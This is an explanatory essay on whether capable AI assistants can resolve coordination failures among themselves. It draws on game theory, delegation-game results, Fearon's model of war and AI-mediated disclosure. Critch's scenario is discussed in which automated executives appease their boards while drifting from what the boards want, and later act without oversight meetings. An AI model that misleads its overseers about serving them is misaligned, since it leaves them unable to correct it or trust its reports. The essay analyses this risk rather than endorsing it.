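# Whether AI coordination failures can be left to capable AI assistants

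## What a coordination failure between AI systems is, and three things one could delegate

An AI assistant is an AI system that advises or acts for a person or organisation. It may compare suppliers, draft a contract, or handle the whole negotiation. Its overseer is the person or organisation it acts for, who can instruct or correct it. Economists and many AI researchers call the overseer the "principal". As assistants take on more of this work, they deal with assistants that act for other overseers, and the overseers seldom want exactly the same thing.

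Dealings between AI assistants can end badly even when every assistant works as its makers intended. A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for every party than another they could have reached together. People often fail in this way. A strike can cost workers and the company more than the sum in dispute, a lawsuit can use up the contested inheritance, and two governments can fight a war that both would have made concessions to avoid. Private information and unenforceable promises contribute to many wars. Some people who think about advanced AI expect that sufficiently capable assistants, loyal to their overseers, will find the better outcome by themselves, so nobody needs to work on the problem now. Others think people will still have to decide how to use AI in bargaining, what to let it commit to, and what to settle before such assistants exist.

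The dispute is hard to follow without two small games, because a remedy that works in one of them does little in the other.

### Two games

Game theorists call an outcome Pareto-efficient when no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "conflict" for any outcome that falls short of this among agents whose goals partly differ. This includes overfishing a lake as well as war. They use "miscoordination" for cases where agents share a goal but fail to achieve it, as when two oncoming cars swerve to the same side of the road. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but they don't expect the same of conflict, which they think could get worse as systems become more capable.

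The best-known model of such a conflict is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two firms have agreed to swap research data. Each can cooperate by sending its real data or defect by sending worthless data. The payoffs in the table come from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). The first number in each cell is the row firm's payoff and the second is the column firm's.

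| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column. Both defect and get 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated.

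Both firms already know everything about the game, so better information would not help. They lack a credible commitment, meaning a binding promise or threat that the other side can verify. A contract with a penalty clause is one, and so is a general burning his boats to remove the option of retreat. The Prisoner's Dilemma can be solved by a conditional commitment, whose content depends on what the other side does or has committed to. Row binds itself to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates. Column then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues point to a real case in American politics, where some states have promised their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same.

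The other game is Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends, Row and Column, want to go to a concert together. Row prefers Bach and Column prefers Stravinsky, but each would rather go to the other's choice together than go alone. The payoffs come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021).

| Bach or Stravinsky | Column picks Bach | Column picks Stravinsky |
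|---|---|---|
| **Row picks Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a bargaining problem, a situation with several Pareto-efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently. Stastny and colleagues also require each of those outcomes to be an equilibrium, so that no party gains by departing from it alone. This condition rules out the lopsided outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They are Pareto-efficient too, but the firm that sent real data and received rubbish would change its choice.

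Suppose Row uses the same remedy here and commits to picking whatever Column picks. Column then picks Stravinsky, so the friends end up together, but at the concert Column prefers. Each would therefore rather receive this promise than make it. Row might do better by committing unconditionally to Bach, but Column can commit to Stravinsky in the same way. If both do so, as even clever bargainers might, they go to separate concerts and get 0 each. A commitment can help in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it can remove the temptation to cheat, but in Bach or Stravinsky neither friend is tempted to cheat, and the problem is that they disagree about which agreement to make.

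In this version the friends can simply toss a coin that both can see, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. The game is symmetric, so any impartial standard of fairness supports the coin toss. But if the payoffs are 4, 1 for Bach and 2, 2 for Stravinsky, as in Stastny and colleagues' version, different standards lead to different choices. Someone who wants the largest total picks Bach (5 against 4). Someone who cares most about the worse-off friend picks Stravinsky (2 against 1). Someone who follows the mathematician John Nash and maximizes the product of the two payoffs still tosses the coin, because the friends then expect 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5, while either concert on its own gives 4. All of these are respectable principles, and two people who hold different ones can each think the other unreasonable.

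Stastny and colleagues tested whether this matters for learning agents. They used training methods designed to produce cooperation in four games, two with a single obvious cooperative outcome and two asymmetric bargaining problems, and then paired agents that had trained separately. In the first two games, these pairs typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, they did a little worse when both agents pursued the same standard of fairness and much worse when they pursued different ones. In one bargaining problem, an agent built to punish cheating treated some of its partner's attempts at a fair division as cheating and retaliated. These systems were tiny compared with any current assistant, so the experiment is poor evidence about what today's models would do. It does confirm the logic of the tables, because it shows that a training method can be good at sustaining cooperation without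 giving agents a way to agree on what cooperation should consist of.

### Faithful assistants, bad result

Much AI safety work aims at intent alignment, which an AI system has when it is trying to do what its overseer wants. (This wording is close to that of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on the worst outcomes advanced AI could bring.) The definition covers one assistant and one overseer. Dafoe and colleagues call this the "vertical" problem and distinguish it from the "horizontal" problem between two or more overseers whose wishes all count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one, as an ordinary purchase shows.

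Suppose two small furniture makers each have an AI assistant that buys timber. A sawmill offers them a bulk price if they place a joint order for a single kind of wood by Friday. If they order oak, the first firm saves $4,000 and the second $1,000. If they order beech, each saves $2,000. If they order separately, neither saves anything. The first firm's assistant proposes oak, truthfully saying that it saves the most money overall. The second firm's assistant proposes beech, truthfully saying that it treats both firms alike. Each has some reason to think the other will give way before the deadline, so each holds out for the order that saves its own firm more. Friday passes, and both firms pay the full price, though either order would have saved them both money. Yet an owner who read the messages afterwards would see that the assistant had told no lies and had tried throughout to do what the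 owner wanted.

The first firm could pay the second to accept oak, and any payment between $1,000 and $2,000 would leave both better off than beech would. This would increase their combined gain, but the two assistants would still have to bargain over the amount, because each extra dollar for one firm is a dollar less for the other.

Serving an overseer also differs from serving everybody in cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well, but if every assistant does it, the restaurants are fully booked but have too few guests.

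Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) proved a theorem to this effect in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each person hands all decisions to one machine agent, and the agents play against each other. The theorem shows that even if every agent has exactly its overseer's preferences and always makes the best reply to what the others do, some games have a single equilibrium, in which the overseers lose almost everything they could have had. A Prisoner's Dilemma with more extreme numbers illustrates this. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 10 and mutual defection gives each 0.1, while a lone defector gets 10.1 and its victim gets 0. Defecting gains an agent only 0.1 whatever the other does, but that is enough to make two perfectly faithful and rational agents defect. Each overseer then gets 9.9 less than under mutual cooperation, a loss of about 98 per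 cent of the distance between the worst payoff and the best.

Sourbut and colleagues' framework includes a further quantity that would prevent this failure, collective capability, which is how far the agents manage, by whatever means, to avoid the losses that their selfish incentives would otherwise cause. If the agents have it in full, along with faithfulness and individual skill, the result is Pareto-efficient for the overseers. But collective capability is measured by results, so it is nearly circular to say that agents with enough of it will cooperate. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that collective and individual capability can come in any combination. Whether the two will rise together as AI systems become better at everything else is an empirical question, and a large part of the disagreement is about it.

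Developers could build assistants that always give way, but they have a commercial reason to build tougher ones. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit in the training course of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, grants that no law of nature makes AI bargain as selfishly as people do. But it argues that firms can make money from assistants that think strategically and resist exploitation. In the furniture makers' case, an assistant that always gave way would have got the first firm its joint order, but in beech, leaving the firm $2,000 worse off than with the order it wanted. The owner might look for a tougher assistant next time.

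### Delegating the negotiation, the policy or the research

People who say they would leave all this to AI may mean quite different things. One is delegating the negotiation, where the AI exchanges offers in a particular bargain, and perhaps closes the deal, within limits the overseer has set. The owner of the first furniture firm might instruct the assistant to propose oak with an even split of the savings, to fall back on beech if the other side refuses, and to place an order by the end of Friday whatever happens. The owner would then have made the most important choices before the negotiation began.

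If the owner had said only "get us a good deal", the assistant would have had to make those choices too. The owner would then be delegating the policy, letting AI choose the principles by which it bargains. These include the standard of fairness it appeals to, the point at which it walks away, the commitments it makes and its response to threats. Stastny and colleagues suggest a partial version of this, in which agents could deliberate together about which principle should select the outcome. In their experiments, agents willing to switch between standards of fairness failed to agree much less often, but when a flexible agent met one that would accept only its own standard, the flexible agent ended up playing by that standard. An overseer might therefore hesitate to let an AI decide how flexible to be, since the overseer bears the consequences.

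One could also delegate the research, leaving AI to study why negotiations between capable agents collapse and what commitments or procedures would prevent this. This involves no bargaining. In practice it mostly means waiting, on the grounds that future systems will do the work faster and better than people can now.

Someone can consistently accept one of these and reject another. A foreign ministry might have AI systems research the records of failed treaty talks but refuse to let them negotiate with the other side. A retailer might let assistants negotiate with its suppliers under rules that its managers wrote. Some people would eventually trust a very capable assistant with the policy, but want human researchers to study bargaining first, so that overseers can tell a good choice of principles from a bad one before they delegate that choice.

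Reasons for delegating one of the three do not carry over to the others either. If assistants turn out to strike good bargains over timber, that is a reason to let them negotiate over timber. It is much weaker evidence that they would choose well among principles that will bind a company or a country for decades. It is not evidence about whether the research can wait, which depends on whether capable AI researchers arrive before the bargains that matter. Anyone asking whether people can leave coordination failures to capable AI therefore needs to specify whether they mean the negotiation, the policy or the research, and when they would hand it over.

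Until recently the question was mostly theoretical. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced AI agents as relatively rare, though some were already trading million-dollar assets. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic ran a one-week experiment, described in *Project Deal*, in which its Claude models represented both the buyers and the sellers in a small classified-ads market for employees in its San Francisco office. Agents that act for shoppers have also begun to visit ordinary retailers. The payments trade publication PYMNTS reports in *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) that retailers cannot yet tie those visits to sales, and that trust and accountability are still problems.

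## The argument for leaving coordination to capable AI

People who expect AI systems to solve their own coordination failures have much more capable assistants in mind than today's shopping agents. Their argument has four premises:

1. Conflict costs every party something, so each would prefer some deal to a fight.
2. Capable AI systems are better than people at finding such deals, checking that the other side keeps to them, and enforcing them.
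3. An aligned AI assistant uses this ability for its overseer, and asks the overseer when it is unsure.
4. Such assistants will exist before the dangerous bargains arise.

If all four are true, anyone who wants to prevent disastrous conflict between AI systems should work on alignment and leave the bargaining to the systems that result.

A lawsuit illustrates the first premise. Suppose two companies dispute a patent worth $10 million. In court each has an even chance of winning and pays $1 million in legal fees, so each expects to come away with $4 million. Both would do better with any out-of-court split that gives each more than $4 million, such as $5 million each. Strikes and wars leave similar room for a deal. But the premise guarantees only that some better deal exists, and the companies still have to agree on how to divide the $2 million they would save in legal fees. The premise can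 fail when the people who choose the conflict aren't the ones harmed by it, as when two governments gain prestige from a war that ordinary citizens fight.

The case for having an AI negotiate a single contract needs the first three premises to hold only for that contract, but the case for putting off research on bargaining failure also needs the fourth.

### Cheaper deals

Most of the published support is for the second premise. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) explain why mutually beneficial trades don't happen now. The parties may never discover each other, the deal may cost too much to arrange, one side may refuse to share private information, or one side may have no way to bind itself. Probably all major countries would prefer a world without biological weapons, for example, but an agreement to eliminate them is very hard to verify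 and enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could help with all of these obstacles by supplying a huge workforce of brokers and better ways to monitor and enforce treaties. They also warn that it could make extortion easier and so shift power to whoever is most willing and able to make credible threats. A party could use better ways of binding itself to back up threats as well as promises.

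Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbor could settle their dispute without regulation. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result costs too much, so governments impose blunt rules instead. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects people's AI agents to remove most of that cost. In his main example, a delivery truck plans its route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent broadcasts a price for driving down the street, and the truck's agent immediately decides whether to pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbor is in labor and needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price for her.

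Krier knows that people might hold out for absurd sums. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, he suggests that the owners privately enter the least they would accept and let software turn the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Every owner gets the same price, so he thinks nobody gains by exaggerating. But if that price is the highest figure entered, any owner can raise it by entering more than all the others, at the risk of losing the deal for everyone. Krier suggests other remedies, such as a tax on the price an owner claims, but somebody has to impose the tax.

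Krier acknowledges limits to his scheme. A court must be able to make the trucking company pay a fee its agent agreed to. Society has to decide whether the residents start with a right to clean air or the company with a right to pollute. No outside power can hold a government to its own promises, though Krier hopes more transparency would give governments more reason to keep them. And agents cannot bargain with someone who intends to release a pathogen, so the state has to prevent that by force. These limits matter to the broader argument because the most dangerous bargains are between states, which have no court above them. Krier says only that the approach might one day help with disputes between states. His essay gives good reason to expect better deals over traffic and noise in a country with working courts, but much less reason to expect them between rival powers.

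In *trade or merge?*, an email to a discussion list, the computer scientist Wei Dai (2008) compared AIs to companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates a larger organization whose staff have aims of their own. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies, because two AIs could create a third to act for both. In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he predicted that AIs would probably coordinate more easily than people and on a larger scale, for example by combining their goals in this way. They would then need no courts or laws to keep the peace among themselves.

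Dai was worried about what this means for corrigible AI systems, which let people shut them down or change how they work. Such a system seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way. If being able to merge gives AI systems an advantage, corrigible ones will be at a disadvantage. The second and third premises are therefore in tension, because the most efficient and reliable way for AIs to keep a deal may be one that an assistant can't use while its overseer can still step in.

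### Misaligned or aligned

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe and dispute a shorter argument for the same conclusion. The argument is that if superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans, is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over and other problems will no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve those problems, so alignment is the only problem worth working on beforehand. They accept this reasoning for some kinds of work. For example, if AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, there is little point in paying people to search for drugs by hand today. But they reject it as a general rule, because some challenges arrive before aligned superintelligence does and some opportunities to deal with them end early.

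The dilemma is weaker still when the problem is bargaining, because it treats aligned superintelligence as a single system that serves people in general. Even if a company in California and a ministry in Beijing each had a loyal superintelligence, a defender of the dilemma would still need the first three premises to show that the two systems would find a good compromise.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) includes a version of the hopeful half, that aligned superintelligence could advise on world-scale decisions and help coordinate efforts to avoid war. He gives no argument for this, because his subject is how long to wait before launching such a system. He also considers a pessimistic case in which systems just short of that level first make the world more dangerous, perhaps by raising the stakes between states enough to trigger a major war. If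 this happens, the fourth premise is false, because the dangerous bargains will have come before the assistants that could handle them. Bostrom sees this danger as a reason to keep any pause at that stage fairly short. People who share his view might therefore respond to doubts about the fourth premise by hurrying towards aligned superintelligence rather than studying bargaining in the meantime.

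### Christiano and Critch

The most detailed public debate about the third premise took place in 2021, after the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his main story, companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and companies that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster and faster and sell people many cheap goods. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Eventually industry uses up or destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

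Critch then changed the details so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of being bypassed, but the story ends the same way. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group than that person alone. Critch concluded that aligning individual AI systems might not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

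Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the systems in the story were simply misaligned. He asked why AIs loyal to the companies' shareholders would maximize production instead of benefiting the shareholders, who need farmland and oxygen like everyone else. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

Critch answered with a story about a board and its automated chief executive. At first, regular meetings keep the system close to what the board wants. But the meetings are slow and competitors are gaining ground, so the board tells the system to act without meetings, even after it warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree on a halt, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In this version, the boards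 lose control because they failed to reach an agreement. Critch therefore thought that an additional researcher would do more good by working on bargaining than on alignment, which technology companies already had strong reasons to pay for.

Christiano disagreed. He considered a system that keeps its board happy from one decision to the next, while drifting away from what the board really wants, a central example of misalignment. He also doubted that humane companies would lose much to competition. Suppose the average owner saves and reinvests 99 per cent of income, while one owner saves only 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share would have fallen by about half. (If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by a little less than a third, which helps his case.) At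 that pace, people could afford to look after themselves for a very long time.

Christiano and Critch disagreed partly over the word "alignment". Christiano mostly judged systems as aligned or misaligned, while Critch thought of alignment as a matter of degree and distrusted any argument that treats nearly aligned systems as completely aligned. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself as many times is practically zero. This is also an objection to the dilemma about superintelligence, which omits systems that are mostly aligned.

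Christiano and Critch still disagreed on substance. Christiano's objection works against the original story, in which the companies pursue opaque goals left over from their training, but less well against boards that choose to loosen their own control. An aligned chief executive could warn its board, but the board would still need competitors to agree to slow down, and Christiano granted that alignment doesn't automatically make a system good at bargaining. He thought, though, that coordination among reasonably aligned AIs would be much like coordination among people, and that improving existing human institutions was generally more valuable than most of the technical research Critch favored.

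Other people in the discussion supplied the missing step. One asked why many automated chief executives wouldn't each go to their boards, describe the danger, propose a joint scheme and start negotiating it with the other companies. If aligned systems were that capable, they could also develop the bargaining methods that Critch wanted people to research now. Another thought the decisive bargains would be between a handful of governments. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that an uncontrolled race would kill them too, and the great powers have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He thought it unlikely but possible that the United States and China would knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers. He also thought the more important coordination problems come earlier, between people, while the technology is still under development. Anyone who agrees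 with him can leave much of the technical research to AI but has little reason to believe the fourth premise.

A skeptic in the thread imagined governments handing military decisions to AI systems that excel at other things but handle conflict poorly. The systems honestly recommend a dangerous strategy, the leaders accept it, and a war starts that nobody wanted. The reply was that an AI powerful enough to be given such authority ought to forecast the danger. That seems right for a system with no weak spots, but the skeptic's leaders make the common mistake of assuming that an adviser skilled in many fields must be skilled in this one too.

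More recently, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defends Critch's position, arguing that an AI could follow a specification of good behavior perfectly and still take part in harmful collective dynamics. Christiano's question of which decision the overseer would have objected to is a fair test of this claim. Sometimes the overseer would not have objected to any of them, as when every diner's assistant books a table at every restaurant in town.

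### Competition at many levels

Similar objections arose in a later debate about "gradual disempowerment", the worry that people could gradually lose their influence as AI takes over their economic and political roles. An objector argued that people start out owning capital and could each have a cheap, excellent and loyal AI representative. These representatives could use whatever strategies others use to gain wealth and power, so their owners would roughly keep their share of both, at least if they saved enough. The objector thought this would work tolerably well even without much coordination, and that where competition did cause harm, such as industry heating the planet, protecting people would not cost very much.

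One defender of the worry about coordination failures conceded that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough. But he doubted that it would end races to the bottom, because competition happens at so many levels. In his example, a government uses a slightly superhuman AI internally. Some officials want its instructions to put world peace first and others want them to put domestic interests first, so the AI gets a muddle of both. It never works out cooperation with other countries, while factions at home compete to rewrite its instructions. In the end it mostly serves the growth of one power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalized.

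The third premise assumes an overseer who wants something and can answer when the assistant asks. In this example the overseer is a quarrelling government, so its members must bargain with each other over the assistant's question before bargaining with the foreign power can begin. The objector agreed that such infighting could be catastrophic if it left AI with goals seriously at odds with humanity's. The objector and the defender still disagreed about how hard it would be to coordinate at all these levels. The defender thought that things might turn out fine if it were easy, but that if it were hard people might knowingly walk into the trap. Neither estimated the difficulty.

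Critics of the argument can accept that AI bargaining would rarely fail. Anthony DiGiovanni, one such critic, thinks that smart agents would avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. But a rare failure between great powers could still do enormous damage.

The next section examines the premises that conflict leaves room for a deal and that capable AI is better at finding and keeping one, by looking at the causes of conflict that AI could remove. The section after it looks for a cause that would remain even between very capable bargainers. Later sections examine whether aligned assistants would prevent the conflicts their overseers reject and, to test the premise about timing, which work can wait. The measures that overseers could take in advance are insurance in case any of the premises fails. Two sections on experiments return to the evidence on whether more capable models cooperate better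 and whether AI agents serve the people they represent.

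## Private information and broken promises: causes of conflict that capable AI could remove

Allan Dafoe, first author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, calls the strong form of the second premise the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. The hypothesis is that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. It looks most plausible when considered alongside an older question from political science, which is why rational governments fight when both know beforehand that fighting will harm them. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main answers, and capable AI might be able to remove both causes.

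### The deals that beat war

Suppose sides A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it otherwise. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b. A therefore expects p − a from a war and prefers any larger share to fighting. B expects 1 − p − b, so it prefers any split that gives A less than p + b. Every split that gives A between p − a and p + b is better for both sides than war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

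If p is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. Both would rather accept any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than fight. The width of this range equals the war's total cost, 0.2, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

The model assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize. They can't split a throne or a holy site, but they can add money to the deal, trade the throne or site against some other issue, or draw lots. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But the loser of a lottery may fight anyway unless something binds it to accept the result, as the researcher Jesse Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*

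### Secrets

Now suppose only B knows its cost of fighting. The cost is either 0.1 or 0.3, and A thinks 0.3 is three times as likely. A makes one demand, which B can accept or answer with war. If A demands 0.7, B accepts in either case, because the remaining 0.3 is at least as good as fighting. If A demands 0.9, B accepts if its cost is 0.3 and fights if its cost is 0.1. A then has a 75 per cent chance of getting 0.9 and a 25 per cent chance of a war worth 0.5 to it, for an average of 0.8. That is better than a certain 0.7, so a rational A demands 0.9 and accepts a 25 per cent chance of a war that both sides would rather avoid.

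State A learns nothing by asking state B what a war would cost it. B gets a better offer if A believes the cost is low, so B will claim a low cost whatever the truth. Fearon finds this pattern in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 18 July 1914 Germany's secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but such warnings had little effect on what German leaders believed. Mobilizing troops is more convincing, because a state that is bluffing may not dare to do it, but it also makes war more likely.

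The sides can also disagree about who would win. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. If Russia put its chances at 90 per cent and war would have lost each side the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize, Russia would have wanted at least 80 per cent of the prize and Japan at least 40 per cent, which is more than the whole. Japan's estimate was better informed, because its spies had studied the Russian forces and it knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

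Two general staffs can reach different forecasts even from the same facts, because war is complicated. Fearon sets these cases aside as failures of reasoning. They are the easiest for capable AI to fix, since better forecasters working from the same evidence should disagree less. Better forecasting would not have resolved the Japanese case, because Russia lacked the evidence.

### Promises

Fearon's other explanation for war doesn't depend on private information. Suppose attacking first gives an advantage, so that A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first but 0.45 if B does. To refrain from attacking, A now needs a share above 0.65 and B needs one above 0.45, which add up to more than 1. Both would do better with a peaceful 60–40 split of the territory than if they rushed to attack at the same time, but neither can trust the other to wait. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages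 are often this large. He thinks they usually make other causes of war worse by narrowing the bargaining range.

He considers shifts in power more important. Suppose the territory yields a yearly income, and A has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year but a 60 per cent chance from next year on. A can't make a binding promise not to use its new strength. Even if A gives up the whole territory this year, B can expect at most 40 per cent of the income in each later year, for a total of 4.6 years' income over ten years. If B attacks now, it has a 70 per cent chance of keeping everything, which is worth 7 years' income less the cost of the war. Unless the war costs more than the difference, B does better by attacking now. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to a state that is about to develop superintelligence. It argues that secrets and,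 especially, unenforceable promises create a significant risk that a rival will attack first.

### Proof in place of bluffing

The simplest remedy for secrets is verified disclosure, in which a party proves what it would otherwise only assert. Clifton suggests that an AI system could let its counterpart examine a copy of it until satisfied. Disclosure can help even when it is voluntary. In the example with the secret cost, if B's cost were 0.1, B would prove it, and A would demand only 0.7. If B stayed silent, A would know that B had the higher cost and would safely demand 0.9. Neither case would lead to war. Economists call this unraveling, because each party that proves its strength makes the silence of the rest more revealing.

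Unraveling fails when the proof gives away too much, as it would have for Japan. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) models such a case. One country's army may be weak or strong, and has a weak point in one of two places. The rival would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it won't guess. Inspectors assessing the army's strength would also learn where the weak point is. A strong country therefore refuses inspection, and if the rival thinks the country is probably weak, it makes an offer too harsh for a strong country to accept, and they go to war.

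In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, the strong country's program reveals its secrets only to a program that has committed to the agreed split and to not exploiting what it learns. They prove that with this ability, the parties can reach any efficient deal that leaves each of them at least as well off as it would be if the others were trying to punish it. To keep the secrets safe in practice, they suggest that both AI systems put copies of themselves in a sealed computer. The copies read each other's code and may send out only what the deal allows. If a copy tries to send anything else, the computer erases its contents.

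They describe this as an ideal that no current institution or AI system can meet. Clifton also expects some facts to be hard to prove at any level of skill, for instance when only resource-intensive simulations of a complex party could show how willing it is to fight. A more ordinary difficulty arises when an AI acts for people. An assistant can reveal its own code, but the secret may be in a general's safe or a president's mind. Even if the assistant can prove that it honestly reports what its overseer said, the overseer may not have told it the truth.

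### Mediators that keep secrets

Another remedy is a mediator that hears both sides' private information and proposes a deal without revealing either side's information to the other. The research group Forethought describes an AI version in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, part of its 2026 series *Design sketches for a more sensible world*. Each party talks openly to its own AI delegate, and the delegates talk to a neutral AI mediator, which searches for terms that everyone will like. The delegates then bring the parties a proposal and an explanation of why it would be hard to get more.

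A mediator of this kind prevents leaks, but the parties can still lie to it, and their incentive to lie can block deals that would benefit both. Suppose a seller and a buyer are negotiating over a used machine. Each knows only what the machine is worth to itself, and thinks the other's value is equally likely to be any figure from $0 to $10,000. Ideally the machine would change hands whenever the buyer values it more. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no scheme can guarantee this if both parties are free to stay out, neither can prove its value, and no outsider puts in money. The theorem applies whenever the two values are independent and each can fall anywhere in a range that overlaps the other's.

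But what a party says affects the price. In one scheme, both write down a price and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A seller who values the machine at $4,000 does best to ask for $5,167, and a buyer who values it at $6,000 does best to offer $4,833, so they don't trade and lose a joint gain of $2,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that for this example no voluntary, unsubsidized scheme does better on average. This scheme completes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $2,500, so it misses about 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales. Because these are the least valuable ones, it loses about 16 per cent of the possible gain.

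A confidential mediator cannot get around the theorem, because the proof already allows for one. A broker could hear both true values in secret, work out how each party would have shaded its price, and carry out whatever trade would have followed. Neither party would have any reason to lie, but the broker would miss the same sales as direct bargaining. Every set of bargaining rules has an equivalent broker, so the proof covers them all, however clever the software behind them.

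Capable AI could get around the theorem only by changing its conditions. The most important condition is that neither party can prove its value. DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure removes this condition, since the deal then depends on facts that the parties have verified. AI brokers could also gather many traders in one place. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by the economist Preston McAfee that works out which trades are worthwhile, drops the least valuable one if necessary, and uses the excluded pair's bids to set prices for everyone else. No trader gains by lying, and losing one trade matters little in a large market. Firms that could reliably bind themselves might also join a scheme before they knew their values. A firm might then have to go through with a sale on which it expected to lose, but both firms could expect to gain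 over many sales.

Other conditions would stay the same. Software can't change how widely people's valuations vary, which matters a great deal. If every seller valued the machine below $4,000 and every buyer valued it above $6,000, a fixed price of $5,000 would always work. Two great powers also can't become a crowded market. And somebody has to pay the subsidy, which in the example is about $1,667 per negotiation, as much as the average gain from trade.

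These losses may be tolerable in ordinary commerce. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the parties lose at most half of the possible gains to private information if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. But while the seller still has the machine after a failed sale, failure to agree on a treaty can lead to a war that harms both sides, even if they came close to agreeing.

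Mediators face a different difficulty in the example with the secret cost. The odds of victory are common knowledge, so a mediator could propose a 60–40 split without asking B anything, and both sides would prefer it to war whatever B's cost is. But A expects 0.8 from its ultimatum, so it has little reason to call in a mediator who will offer it 0.6.

Forethought accepts, in line with the impossibility theorems, that parties will sometimes do best by misleading the mediator, and hopes for designs that make such occasions rare or hard to recognize. It also describes AI arbitrators that settle disputes cheaply under a contract, and AI auditors that check whether a party is keeping a deal. The two sides would agree on the questions, the auditor would look through all of one side's data and report its answers to both, and the operator would then delete the data. This directly addresses broken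 promises, because many agreements fail when there is no way to check them without exposing secrets.

Forethought thinks people can already experiment with such tools for small matters, but that high-stakes negotiation needs security that isn't possible today. It also says that nobody has solved the problem of making a delegate serve its overseer's deeper interests, and that arbitrators can't yet prove they are neutral. It expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses, although the stakes in diplomacy may be much higher.

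Forethought warns that a confidential channel that helps two governments avoid a war could also help companies fix prices, criminals organize, a small group plan a coup or AI companies collude against everyone else. It also worries that automated agreements could replace the social habits that now encourage decent behavior, and that wealthy parties could benefit first. It still favors building carefully chosen versions, partly because it expects somebody to build these tools anyway. That is a reason for people to work on the design now, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they can leave the whole matter to later AI.

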